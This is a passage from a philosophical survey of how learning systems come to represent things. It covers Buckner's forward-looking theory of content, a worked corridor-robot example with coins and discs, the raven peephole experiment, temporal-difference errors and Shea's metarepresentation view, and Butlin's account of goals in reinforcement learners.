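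A parent will often correct the child by saying "that's a tiger". The child hears the word as one more input, just as James saw the labels on the bottles, and she still has to work out which features go with it. So although the parent looks like the teacher that the theory was meant to do without, the parent doesn't fill that role.

What a child's state is about depends on which revision is in fact overwhelmingly likely, so some children's states may not be about cats. If a state is roughly as close to tigers as to cats, learning may split it in two. Buckner allows that this might be so at age three but not at five.

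The theory also rules out errors that an agent could never discover. If an agent could never learn to tell a certain counterfeit from a coin, however much evidence it had, then it is not mistaken when it treats the counterfeit as a coin. Buckner accepts this because he wants scientists to be able to settle disputes about content by showing an animal its mistakes and watching how it changes. They could not do so if contents depended on distinctions the animal could never learn.

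### Discs in the corridor

For the corridor robot, the answer depends on what it predicts. Suppose it predicts only reward, and the designers repeatedly put a disc at the right-hand end while the counter still registers discs. The robot predicts a reward close to 1, rolls right and receives 1. The error is too small to shift its expectation towards coins. The content is then something like *round yellow thing* or *thing that the counter registers*, which is close to what Dretske's rule gives. If the designers changed the counter to ignore discs, each disc would at first produce an error of about 1. The robot would then learn to expect reward from coins only, as long as its camera could detect some difference between discs and coins.

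In an extended version of the example, the robot also has a gripper that weighs whatever it lifts and a network that forecasts the weight from the last camera picture. Coins weigh 10 grams and discs 2 grams, and coins have a ridged edge that shows faintly in the picture. Leaving out the empty run, the robot has lifted 97 coins and two discs. If the network makes the same forecast for both, the forecast with the smallest average squared error is their mean weight, about 9.8 grams. A disc then produces an error of nearly 8 grams, even though the counter rewards it.

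After many discs, the network will probably start to use the ridged edge, and the state that used to forecast 9.8 grams will come to respond only to coins. On Buckner's theory, this later response makes the state an expectation of coins even before the change. The counter still somewhat favours merging coins and discs, because both predict the same reward. The network will separate them only if the difference in weight has a stronger effect.

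The robot will keep rolling towards discs because they still bring reward. Someone who watched only where it went would not see that it had learned to tell coins from discs. Its expectation could be about coins while its goal is to reach anything the counter registers. The theory helps less with the goal, since a goal can be unsatisfied but not incorrect.

### Ravens at the peephole

Buckner has also used these ideas in an experiment on the long-disputed question of whether animals represent what others see. Low-ranking chimpanzees prefer food that a dominant rival cannot see. Some researchers conclude that the chimpanzees represent the rival's seeing. Sceptics answer that they need only represent its *line of gaze*, which runs from its head or eyes to the first opaque object. The two sides have largely agreed about the data for two decades. But if an animal's state is about seeing, the animal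 should be able to learn new signs of being seen that do not involve anyone's gaze.

In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) looked for this ability in ravens, which hide food and steal from one another's stores. They gave a raven food in one of two adjoining rooms. The wall between the rooms had windows with wooden covers, and each cover had a peephole that the experimenters could open or close.

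| Condition | Window covers | Peepholes | Next room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | open | closed | another raven, which the first could see and hear |
| Non-observed | closed | closed | another raven, which the first could only hear |
| Peephole | closed | one open | no raven, but a hidden loudspeaker playing raven sounds |

Before the peephole trials, each raven learned to look through a peephole while a person in the next room hid a piece of cheese. The raven then went next door to find it. One of the ten was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out. The other nine had used a peephole to steal food, but had never hidden food near an open peephole or seen another raven use one.

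With a peephole open, the ravens finished hiding their food faster than in the non-observed condition (p = 0.012) and went back less often to improve the hiding place (p = 0.024). Bugnyar and colleagues found no significant difference between the peephole and observed conditions. With nine birds, that is weak evidence of no difference, especially for speed (p = 0.08), so the comparison with the non-observed condition is more convincing. The ravens still went back to look at their stores and cut down only on touching them, so the strange sounds did not simply make the birds cautious.

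Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that ravens can generalise from their own use of a peephole to the possibility that another raven is watching them. No other raven was present, so the birds could not have been following its gaze. Buckner explains the result by redundancy compression. On his account, the birds had learned that seeing food through a peephole gives the same chance to steal it as seeing it in the open, so they merged the two situations. They could then apply what they already knew about hiding food in the open to peepholes. He infers that the ravens' mental state was about seeing all along, even when line of gaze was the only sign of seeing they had learned.

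Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues (2020), in *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind*, accept that line of gaze spoiled the earlier experiments but think the new one has the same flaw. They explain the result without referring to seeing. In their account, a raven hiding food hears another raven next door, which might be somewhere with an unobstructed path to the hiding spot. The first raven then goes back to its stores less. The sound replaces the sight of a rival, much as a gazelle can tell from a growl in a thicket that there is a tiger. According to Kuznar and colleagues, the only thing in the experiment that affected how the ravens hid their food was whether such a path existed.

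The experiment is therefore evidence against the view that the ravens' state is tied to a fixed list of gaze cues, but it does not show whether the state refers to *seeing* or to *having an unobstructed path*, because an open peephole is a sign of both. On the forward-looking account, the state could refer to one rather than the other only if the ravens met cases such as a blindfolded rival with an unobstructed path, and learned from their mistakes about them. Kuznar and colleagues doubt that any such study could succeed with current methods.

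Another result is hard for both sides to explain. From any one peephole, a raven could see only part of the room, so the birds could have hidden their food out of view. They made an average of 2.78 hiding places out of view and 1.78 in view, but the difference was not significant. Bugnyar and colleagues take this as a possible limit on what ravens understand about seeing. But ravens that tracked unobstructed paths to particular spots should also have chosen the hidden part of the room.

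### Circularity, backward causation and arbitrariness

Buckner's definition explains content by the correction of errors, which may look circular because an error seems to be a failure to match the content. He replies that the agent detects errors without knowing what its state is ultimately about. When the birdwatcher's "duck" state becomes active, the birdwatcher predicts quacking and feathers because of earlier learning. If there is no quacking, the prediction has failed. The birdwatcher need not know that the thing is not a duck, and may not know which feature to attend to more closely next time.

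The reply works, but it relies on the simpler contents of the inputs. A state that indicates quacking has that role because of evolution or earlier learning. The definition also requires learning that works properly, and many philosophers explain working properly in terms of a thing's history. So the theory still depends partly on the past. Swampman's brain would revise its states just as Davidson's did, but Buckner would have to say whether its inputs indicated anything and whether its learning had a proper way of working.

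Contrary to another objection, these accounts do not require the future to affect the present, even though on them the end point of learning determines whether a state is wrong now. The network computes each error from the current forecast and the current input, neither of which depends on where the revisions will end. Similarly, we can say that a ball is rolling towards the bottom of a valley without supposing that its future arrival moves it.

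On Buckner's account, a single revision can be as mistaken as a single judgement, so a revision isn't correct simply because the agent made it. Suppose the child decides after her visit to the zoo that kitties are animals that live in houses. She will then be wrong about the first stray cat she meets, and will have to revise again. Only the stable result of the likeliest series of revisions determines a state's content. An unlikely series might carry the state into another basin, and its content would then really have changed.

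### Which environment counts

It is harder to say which environment the definition refers to. This may not matter much for the child, since nearly all children learn about tigers sooner or later, but in the corridor it can decide the answer. Suppose the robot's hidden layer is so small that keeping coins and discs apart would add 5 to the average squared error of its other forecasts. Learning will then tend to separate them only if this reduces the error of the weight forecasts by more than 5.

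| Share of discs among the objects | Best single forecast | Average squared error if the network treats coins and discs alike | Likeliest result of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 g | 1.3 | treats them alike |
| 5% | 9.6 g | 3.0 | treats them alike |
| 10% | 9.2 g | 5.8 | separates them |
| 50% | 6.0 g | 16.0 | separates them |

The robot's expectation is about round yellow things if discs make up less than about 8.5% of the objects in its corridor, and about coins if they make up more. Moving the robot from one kind of corridor to the other would change what its expectation is about without changing anything inside it or in its past.

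This also makes tests hard to interpret. When the designers put out disc after disc, the robot's revisions are evidence of what its expectation is about in an environment full of discs, but they may not show what it was about during training, when discs were rare. Changing the counter raises the same difficulty. If the robot predicts only reward, its expectation comes to be about coins once the counter ignores discs, but it is doubtful that it was about coins while the counter still accepted discs.

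Buckner considers the related question of whether the child's state might just as well develop into one about tigers. He answers that the actual environment determines this, and he welcomes such questions as research topics. He also stresses that agents explore, so what they encounter depends partly on what they do. A defender could therefore take the environment to include everything the robot would encounter if it kept exploring, not just the 100 training runs.

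That is a reasonable answer for a raven in its natural habitat, but it is less helpful for a machine whose owners can put it anywhere and change the counter. Anyone who chooses the environment can choose the content, much as anyone who chose the background conditions could under Dretske's strict test. The problem is smaller when many environments would lead to the same result. If the robot would come to separate coins from discs in almost any corridor where it might end up, it matters little which corridor the designers have in mind.

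### Other theories that start from error

Bickhard's *Representational Content in Humans and Machines* (1993) argues that the standard approaches to representation are incoherent at root. He says any theory of representation must explain how an agent can discover its own errors, since an agent that could not discover them could not learn from them. In his view, theories based on history fail this test because an agent has no access to the history that is supposed to fix its contents, and so cannot compare those contents with what is in front of it. On his own account, *interactivism*, a basic representation indicates that a certain interaction is possible now. If the agent tries the interaction and it does not go as indicated, the agent learns that the indication was false.

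For Bickhard, the robot's expectation would indicate something like the possibility of rolling right and getting a counter reading. A disc that the counter registers fulfills this expectation, whatever the robot might learn about discs later. This avoids the problem of choosing a future environment, because the content depends on what the agent anticipates now. The content is also more modest, and it concerns coins only if the robot also anticipates, for instance, that it could lift the object and that the object would weigh 10 grams.

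Dan Ryder's SINBAD theory has a mechanism closer to Buckner's. Single cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, adjust until their different inputs agree, and so come to respond to clusters of properties that go together. A robot with such cells might well come to respond to coins, since coins usually brought together roundness, yellowness and a weight of 10 grams. But Ryder looks to the past to determine what a model in the cortex represents. In his dissertation, *Neurosemantics* (2002), he holds that this content depends on how evolution designed the machinery that builds the model and on how that machinery has interacted with the environment.

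Buckner worries that past correlations alone can explain how such cells settled, which would bring back Dretske's indeterminacy. Ryder's theory does not have to predict the robot's future, however, and the 97 coins are already on record. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, thinks Ryder does not need functions at all. The mechanism already explains how the cortex comes to detect the sources of correlated properties, and Usher holds that we can explain misrepresentation without asking what the detectors are for.

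Bielecka and Miłkowski pointed out in *Representationalism and Rationality* (2024) that a device can also reduce a discrepancy without detecting an error. Their example is the Watt governor, which measures the speed of a steam engine and adjusts the steam to keep the speed steady. The governor can't check its measurement, so it adjusts the steam even when the measurement is wrong. A more advanced controller could compare two independent indicators of speed to keep track of their accuracy. The corridor robot with only a counter is like the governor. With a camera and a gripper, it has two sources of information about the same object and can check one against the other.

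On this view, an autoencoder represents something only if a later process responds to whether its forecast was accurate. Computing the distance between the forecast and the input is not enough. Bielecka and Miłkowski think that a network that constantly updates itself could meet this condition, and they cite Buckner's work in support. They add that many trained networks detect no discrepancies once their weights stop changing, which matters for language models.

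In earlier work they required only that the agent be able to detect an error, while Buckner also requires a disposition to change so that the error becomes less likely. The difference matters for someone who knows that a straight stick looks bent in water but cannot stop seeing it that way. The person detects the error every time, but the visual state never improves. If detection is enough, the visual state can be about the stick's real shape. If a disposition to change is also necessary, the visual state is about how the stick looks, although the person's considered judgement can still be about its shape.

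Published criticism of the forward-looking theory still seems scarce, but the theory has newer rivals. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, apply Millikan's teleosemantics to predictive systems and combine it with accounts on which a representation resembles the structure of what it represents. They argue that teleosemantics fits well with predictive processing. If so, one can accept that brains or networks work by prediction and still hold that a state's content depends in large part on its users and the history of its function.

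The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more general challenge when he asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus". Everything the person has done so far also fits a rule that agrees with addition for the numbers they have tried and gives 5 for all larger ones. In *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic (2026) concludes that causal theories of reference, teleosemantics and theories that base content on conscious experience all fail to meet this challenge.

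Kripke's objection also applies to theories based on how an agent is disposed to revise its states, because agents are disposed to make bad revisions as well as good ones. Buckner can tell them apart by whether they reduce prediction errors in the long run, without assuming what the state means. This test rules out many odd candidate meanings, including any that would lead to more errors later. It cannot distinguish two properties that would always produce the same inputs in the robot's environment, such as being a coin and being either a coin or a perfect copy of one.

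## What value estimates and prediction errors represent

Prediction errors drive the revisions on which Buckner bases content, but a prediction error is also an internal state in its own right, and it may represent something too. Philosophers have studied this mainly in reinforcement learning, where the usual form is the *temporal-difference error*. Suppose a learner moves from a situation s to the next situation s′ and receives a reward r. The error, written δ, is

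δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the learner's value estimate for the situation it has just left, V(s′) is its estimate for the new situation, and γ is the discount factor. The reward and the discounted new estimate add up to a revised figure for what s was worth, which the learner can compute only after taking the step. If this figure is higher than the old estimate, the error is positive and the learner raises the estimate:

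V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The *learning rate* α determines how far the estimate moves toward the revised figure. At a rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way.

### The error in the corridor

We can divide the robot's corridor into three cells, A, B and C, with the coin just beyond C. The robot starts at A and rolls right, and its estimates depend only on which cell it is in. To keep the numbers round, we assume that every run now ends at a coin, which gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and all estimates start at 0.

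| After run | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.0008 | 0.025 | 0.271 |
| very many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first run, only the last step produces an error. In the second, the robot moves from B to C, whose value is now 0.1. The error is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09, so the value of B rises to 0.009. As Butlin explains, the rule passes credit for a reward back through the actions that led to it.

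Once the estimates have settled, the prediction error is zero at every step. The step from A to B gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the step from B to C gives 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0. The last step gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 because no reward follows it.

If the coin is then removed, the error at the last step is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the value of C falls from 1 to 0.9. If the coin is still missing in the next run, the step from B to C gives an error of −0.09, and the value of B falls to 0.891. The value of A does not change until the third run, when it falls by less than 0.001.

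Suppose instead that the coin is in its place but someone has unplugged the counter. The reward is again 0, the error is again −1, and the value of C again falls to 0.9. Every number the robot computes is the same in both cases, so an engineer reading the errors could tell that a reward had failed to arrive, but not whether there had been a coin.

### What produced an estimate and what would make it correct

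Past rewards produced the robot's estimate of 1 for C, but the estimate is correct only if the robot would receive a discounted total reward of 1 on average from C onwards under its present policy. If the designers remove the coin for good, the estimate is wrong even before the next run, although the robot has been rewarded on every run so far. If an engineer had entered 1 for C before the first run, the estimate would have been correct without any history of reward.

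The estimate also depends on what the robot will do. If a fault made the robot stop at B and stay there, the correct values for A and B would be 0, even though the coin would still be in place.

Value estimates can represent future reward even on a backward-looking theory, which explains their function by their history. On Papineau's rule, their content depends on what is required for their consumer to succeed. The consumer is the part of a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate, and this brings in reward reliably only if the estimates match the reward to come.

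A single error doesn't show that an estimate was wrong. For the original 100 runs, the accurate estimate for the last step was 0.99. With that estimate, each of the 99 rewarded runs produces an error of 0.01 and the unrewarded run produces one of −0.99, so the errors sum to zero. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman note more generally that errors average zero when the values are right.

### Shea on representing one's own estimates

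In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2012) argues that reward prediction errors represent something about the learner's own representations. On Shea's test, a state is a *metarepresentation* if the content of another representation figures in the conditions under which the state is correct or satisfied. Someone who says that a road sign overstates the distance to the next town is talking about the sign's content, whereas someone who says that the sign is rusty is talking only about the sign itself. A creature can have a metarepresentation without having the concept of a representation.

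Shea's main example is the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys that received squirts of fruit juice. An unexpected squirt made the neurons briefly fire faster. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal came about a second before the juice, the neurons responded to the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate, much as the robot's error drops to −1. The neurons were therefore not simply registering reward. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, mentions several notable deviations from the theory, but Shea can rely on a broad scientific consensus that the neurons signal errors in predicting reward.

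Shea treats the error as what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes and directs. It represents that the agent's estimate of the average reward for an action differs from the current feedback, and by how much. It also directs the agent to revise the estimate in proportion to that difference. In the corridor, the −1 represents that the estimate for C was 1 higher than the feedback, and directs the robot to lower it. The estimate represents an amount of reward, so the error passes the test.

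The reference to current feedback is important because the estimate can be exactly correct and still produce an error, as it does in the empty run among the original 100, where the error is −0.99. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post that shares the paper's title, therefore can't be quite right when it describes the content more simply as whether the expectation was correct, too low or too high.

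### Deflationary readings

Shea also considers a deflationary reading of the claim, which takes the state to be about the world and not about the agent's own representations. The robot's error might represent only that a reward was larger or smaller than usual. Shea discusses this strategy in connection with Joëlle Proust's and Peter Carruthers's work on metacognitive feelings, such as the feeling of being unsure of an answer.

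This simple version fails in the corridor. Every run there brings a reward of 1, so no reward is ever larger than usual. But the error at the last step is 1 in the first run, 0.9 in the second and 0.81 in the third. On the deflationary reading, these errors would all be false, although the robot needs exactly these errors in order to learn.

A better, more careful version is that the error could represent the difference between the present reward and a weighted sum of the rewards so far, in which recent rewards count for more. That difference is a fact about the robot's past and not about its representations. The estimate for C equals this sum because it started at 0, so only tampering with the robot could separate this reading from Shea's. Suppose that after long training an engineer changes the value of C from 1 to 0.5. The weighted sum of past rewards is still about 1, so if the error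 represented the difference from that sum, the correct error for the next coin would be 0, which would leave the estimate at 0.5. The robot instead computes an error of 0.5 and raises its estimate to 0.55, which is an improvement. The error is useful because it depends on the current estimate, and this favours Shea's reading.

His reading is even more natural for the earlier steps. The robot receives no reward between A and B, so the error there comes from comparing two of its own estimates.

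By subtracting one stored number from another, a robot can check whether what the two numbers represent agrees. One might object that the resulting error concerns only the vehicles, which are the numbers themselves, and not their contents. *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* answers a similar objection with an analogy to logic. It would be silly to deny that a procedure for finding proofs has anything to do with truth just because it works only on the form of the symbols.

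In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor rejects Shea's view for a different reason. She holds that prediction errors are evaluations, which differ from representations in their purpose and in the standards that apply to them. On this view, the −1 is more like a mark on an essay than a description of the essay. This account fits the directive side of the error well. But if electrical noise turned the −1 into −0.5, the robot would have the wrong size for the gap, which looks very much like misrepresentation. Anyone who takes errors to be evaluations has to explain this as another kind of failure.

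The choice between these readings affects how widespread metarepresentation is. Many people consider it sophisticated, and Shea notes that its existence in animals other than humans, dolphins and some primates is highly controversial. If his reading is right, rodents have it too, and so does a robot that stores three numbers. One could also conclude that this kind of metarepresentation is less impressive than it sounds. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* raises a related worry about theories that explain consciousness by metarepresentation. If every layer of a neural network metarepresented the layer before it, metarepresentation would no longer be special. Shea's test wouldn't count every layer, because a layer can transform its input without having a correctness condition that concerns the input's content.

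The choice matters less for what the robot's goal refers to. On Shea's reading, the prediction error is about the content of the value estimate, so the estimate must have content. But that content need only be an amount of reward, which doesn't favour the view that the goal refers to coins over the view that it refers to discs.

### Predictions about a lever

Pain and Mann extend Shea's analysis to *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain is a hierarchy of models, each of which predicts the activity of the model below it. The lower model sends back the prediction error, and the higher model revises itself or passes on any error it cannot explain. Pain and Mann treat each prediction as a signal in Millikan's sense, with the higher model as its producer and the lower model as its consumer. The roles are reversed for prediction errors.

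Pain and Mann use the example of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. The function of the rat's models is to keep prediction error low over the long term, and doing so makes them more accurate about the world. Pain and Mann argue that explaining this success requires appealing to a relation between the signals and the lever. A prediction therefore represents an external state, such as the lever being down. An error represents how far the sensory input differed from an earlier prediction, which makes it a metarepresentation. The error also has a directive side, because its function is to get the higher model to revise its expectations or to change something in the world.

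The learner that Shea describes tracks only expected reward, whereas a predictive hierarchy tracks many quantities. The hierarchy's errors can therefore be about how a lever looks or feels, as well as the reward it delivers.

In this theory, predictions also serve partly as goals. When the rat is about to press the lever, its brain predicts the sensations of pressing and holds that prediction fixed, so the rat can reduce the error only by moving until the prediction comes true. Pain and Mann accept that the prediction misrepresents the lever until then. This is odd, because someone who plans to run a marathon is not mistaken just because they haven't run it yet. Pain and Mann also say that the prediction has a directive relation to the pressing, so it can be called unsatisfied. But then the same signal is both false and unsatisfied, and the two directions of fit no longer distinguish the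 rat's goal from its expectation.

Pain and Mann consider the objection that a representation of the world cannot depend on a metarepresentation, since there must first be something to metarepresent. They reply that errors keep a model accurate but do not give it its content. They think a model gets its content by resembling the causal structure of the world, perhaps starting from a rough innate structure. Buckner cannot separate content from correction in this way.

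*Predictive processing and the representation wars* argues that predictive processing does not need representations, because predictions and errors concern only nearby conditions and one can explain how they work without saying that they represent anything. On this view, teleosemantics cannot show that they are representations, because it only determines the content of things already accepted as representations.

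Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives a reason for keeping the notion of representation. He argues that even if neuroscientists can identify every neural cause of a movement, they can't understand why that activity produces this behaviour unless the activity is about things in the environment. For example, a list of the signals in the rat's brain would not explain why they so often end with its paw on the lever. The signals' relation to the lever does explain this, though an opponent could accept that relation and still not call it representation.

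### Whether simple learners need representations

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning. The radical enactivists Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin hold that someone can chase and grasp a swirling leaf without representing it. They explain such actions as reactivating and re-enacting earlier ones. Neuroscientists later gave reinforcement learning a thoroughly representational interpretation, which Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) defend in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*. They point out the irony of this, since reinforcement learning descends from the work of behaviourists who wanted to remove mental terms from psychology, an origin that might seem to suit the enactivists.

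Rusanen and colleagues think that enactivists have too narrow an idea of representation. Enactivists have in mind something like a percept, which an object in the environment triggers and which represents how things are. The classic example is the cells in a frog's eye that respond to small dark moving dots. A value estimate, by contrast, stands in for reward that has not yet arrived, so no present object has to trigger it. Its purpose is to help the agent choose actions that bring more reward, not to describe the world.

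Some learners also have a *forward model*, which predicts the state that will follow from an action. Rusanen and colleagues hold that a forward model represents possible future states of the algorithm's own formal environment, not objects in the real world. If the robot's model predicts that rolling right from B leads to C, then "C" is an entry in the robot's list of cells. The list must correspond to the floor well enough for the robot to get about, but they stress that engineers can achieve this in several ways, some of which involve no representation. This answers the enactivists, but anyone who wants to say that the model contains an expectation about a coin still has to explain what connects its entries to coins.

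Rusanen and colleagues take a similar view of reward. When a monkey works for grapefruit, they deny that there is any question of whether its reward signal is about the grapefruit or the glucose in it. How rewarding something is depends on the animal and on how hungry it is. Other philosophers look for something that reward corresponds to. De Font Reaulx contrasts the view that reward consists of signals from innate reinforcers, such as food, with the view that it is the achievement of acquired goals, such as fairness or the well-being of one's children.

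Rusanen and colleagues say that these representations should be judged by how much reward they bring, not by whether they are true. That seems to concede too much. An estimate of 1 for C is wrong if the coin is permanently gone, even if the robot has no better option than rolling right and so loses no reward by the mistake. Value estimates can therefore be inaccurate without reducing reward, which supports the claim that they represent something.

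An enactivist could reply that the robot's numbers are only strengths of habit, which "expected reward" is the engineers' name for. On this view, the numbers rise after reward and make rolling right more likely. This reply is hard to refute for a robot with three cells and one useful action. Rusanen and colleagues allow that a fly, which has few choices and reacts quickly, may manage without representations. The reply is less convincing for a learner that uses a forward model to evaluate actions it has never tried, because it has no habits for those actions.

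### Cached values and models of the world

The corridor robot is a *model-free* learner. It stores the results of past rewards as *cached values* and keeps no record of what leads to what. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) describe a cached value as an idea of how good a reward is without knowledge of which reward it is. The robot's estimate for C would be 1 whether a coin, a disc or a charging point had earned the reward.

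A *model-based* learner stores what its actions lead to and computes values from that. The robot might store that rolling right from C leads to a coin and that a coin is worth 1. It could then compute the same values of 1, 0.9 and 0.81, but the computation would use a state that stands for the coin. Such a robot has expectations about both what it will find and how much reward it will get.

Cached values take little computation to use but are slow to adapt. After the coin disappeared, the cached value of A fell by less than 0.001 over three runs. A model-based robot that discovered the loss could update its model and compute a value of 0 for A before its next run. Researchers use this difference in revaluation experiments, which change what an outcome is worth after training, to find out how an animal makes its choices.

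Gardner and colleagues propose that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting sensory features as well as reward, and that this supports a kind of learning between model-free and model-based. In the corridor, a simple learner of this kind would forecast coins as well as reward and update both forecasts by the temporal-difference rule. Suppose the camera can tell coins from discs, and the robot has so far met only coins.

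| What is at the end | Error in the reward forecast | Error in the coin forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A coin, with the counter working | 0 | 0 |
| A disc, with the counter working | 0 | −1 |
| Nothing | −1 | −1 |
| A coin, with the counter unplugged | −1 | 0 |

The missing coin and the unplugged counter now produce different errors. But the coin forecast is about coins only if the camera signal that corrects it is about coins, so the problem of indeterminacy arises again for the camera signal.

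Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, found evidence of sensory prediction errors in rats. The rats received drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid, which they liked equally well, and the experimenters sometimes switched the flavour without changing the amount. The 30 neurons identified as dopamine neurons fired more after a switch, although the reward's value had not changed. The pattern of activity across the whole group distinguished the two flavours, but single neurons and average activity did not. The pattern did so only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only in the early trials after the change, so the neurons were not simply registering the flavour. In human volunteers who smelled sweet or savoury food odours, the researchers could identify an unexpected odour from midbrain activity about 63%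 of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These results make it harder to treat dopamine errors as only about amounts of reward, as in the simple model that Shea analyses. But the experiments could not separate the absence of the expected flavour from the presence of the new one, so it is unclear which the pattern reflects. Stalnaker and colleagues also leave open whether other brain areas learn from the pattern. If none do, on a theory like Papineau's, which bases content on use, the pattern indicates a flavour without representing it.

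## What makes a state a goal, and a goal for one outcome rather than another

Value estimates steer a learner's behaviour, but a system can respond usefully to its surroundings without having any goals. Part of a heart's function is to beat faster during exercise, but we don't think the heart wants anything. A theory of artificial goals therefore has to explain which learners have goals and which outcome each goal is for.

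### Which learners have goals

Butlin begins with AlexNet, a supervised neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activation may come to correlate with pandas, and training then preserves the link from this pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. The pattern then meets Dretske's conditions for representing pandas. Dretske thought meeting these conditions was also enough for agency. Butlin disagrees, because AlexNet has the function of classifying images but pursues no goal.

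AlexNet never produces an output for the sake of what that output will make possible later. Its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, and its training compares each label only with the correct one. A reinforcement learner's actions affect the situations it will face, and its learning takes this into account. Butlin's main example is *Q-learning*, in which the learner keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each situation.

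The table gives the settled estimates for the robot in its three-cell corridor, with a coin just beyond C. Rolling left from A leaves the robot where it is. The last two columns use a discount factor of 0, so nothing after the next step counts.

| Cell | Right (factor 0.9) | Left (factor 0.9) | Right (factor 0) | Left (factor 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
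| C | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |

With a factor of 0.9, the robot rolls right from A because that leads towards the coin, although the step itself earns nothing. With a factor of 0, it prefers rolling right only at C. Butlin calls behaviour *instrumental* if a system produces it because it contributes to success over a whole run. He counts a system as an agent if it has learned to behave instrumentally, and holds that all and only agents have goals. More exactly, this learning must respond to information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over the run.

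Q-learning and model-based learning both meet this condition. *Monte Carlo control* only averages the total reward that followed each action. It doesn't record which situation an action leads to, but Butlin still counts it as meeting the condition, because the reward totals depend on where the actions led.

A shorter corridor is a borderline case. Suppose every run starts at C and ends after one step, so the robot gets 1 for rolling right and 0 for rolling left. Engineers call this a *bandit problem*. Butlin holds that systems that solve bandit problems are not generally agents, because their choices do not change what they face next. On this view, the robot would have a goal in a three-cell corridor but not in a one-cell corridor, although it rolls right to the same coin in both.

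That seems too strict. Even in the one-cell corridor, the robot learns from how well its action turned out, whereas AlexNet learns from examples labelled with the correct output. So the bandit learner has one of the two features that Butlin uses to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning, and lacks only influence over later situations. It may be better to say that having a goal comes in degrees.

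On Butlin's account, two systems that behave identically can also differ in whether they have a goal. Suppose an engineer records the trained robot's moves and uses supervised learning to make a second robot reproduce them. Both roll right from every cell, but on Butlin's account only the first has a goal. Rolling right is in the second robot's training data because it is useful, but the second robot's learning never responded to that usefulness. Butlin's account is therefore backward-looking, and it implies that the first robot keeps its goal if the engineer freezes its weights, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning.

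*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead argues that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model the results of its possible actions. By that standard, neither robot is an agent, since neither stores what its actions lead to.

None of this determines which outcome the first robot's goal is for. The feedback its learning promotes is reward, which suggests that reward is the goal of every such learner. But Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. Describing that requires a theory of what desires are for.

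### The outcome that ends a desire

On the action-based theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some. Her good feelings about tea are merely associated effects. This isn't enough to determine which outcome the robot has as its goal, because its dispositions bring it to coins, to round yellow things and to the right-hand end. Rolling right also wears down its wheels. An account of the robot's goal has to distinguish the object of the goal from the other effects of pursuing it.

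*Success semantics* develops the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea about how true beliefs lead to successful action. Shojaeenejad's *Success Semantics* (2017) gives the example of believing that there is a desk in the room. A state is this belief if it tends to make someone do what would satisfy their desires if there were a desk there. For instance, someone who has this belief and wants exactly one desk will turn down a friend's offer of another. A desire is for the outcome that the person's actions would bring about if their beliefs were true.

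These definitions are circular, since each relies on the other. If the robot expects a coin and its goal is to get one, rolling right will achieve the goal whenever the expectation is correct. But the same holds if the robot expects a disc and its goal is to get a disc.

The philosopher J. T. Whyte tried to break the circle by starting with *basic desires*, whose content does not depend on what the agent believes. In the reconstruction given in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler, 2006), a desire is for a certain outcome if the desire causes an action that brings the outcome about, the outcome ends the desire, and this makes the desire more likely to cause the same action in future. When someone who wants chocolate finds some in the fridge, getting it ends the desire and makes them more likely to try the fridge next time.

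Whyte included reinforcement because Bertrand Russell's earlier theory, which relied only on what ends a desire, gave the wrong results. A glass of sour milk can end a person's desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end an ambition. But neither is what the person wanted, and neither encourages them to repeat the actions that led to it.

The robot's goal state stops being active when a run ends, even if the end of the corridor is empty. But an empty run lowers the robot's value estimate, so merely reaching the right-hand end does not reinforce rolling right. Both coins and discs end the goal state and bring reward. On Whyte's account, the goal is therefore something like reaching a thing that the counter registers.

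Dretske's rule gives a similar result, but Whyte's account depends on how the outcome would next change the agent's dispositions, not on what happened during training. On Whyte's account, a robot with random weights could therefore have a goal immediately, provided it could learn from the outcome.

### When fulfilment and reinforcement come apart

Suppose that the robot's goal really is to get coins. Reinforcement is then neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving it.

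| What the robot finds | Does it get a coin? | Does this reinforce rolling right? |
|---|---|---|
| A coin, early in training | yes | yes |
| A coin, with the counter unplugged | yes | no |
| A coin, after the estimates have settled | yes | no |
| A disc, early in training | no | yes |

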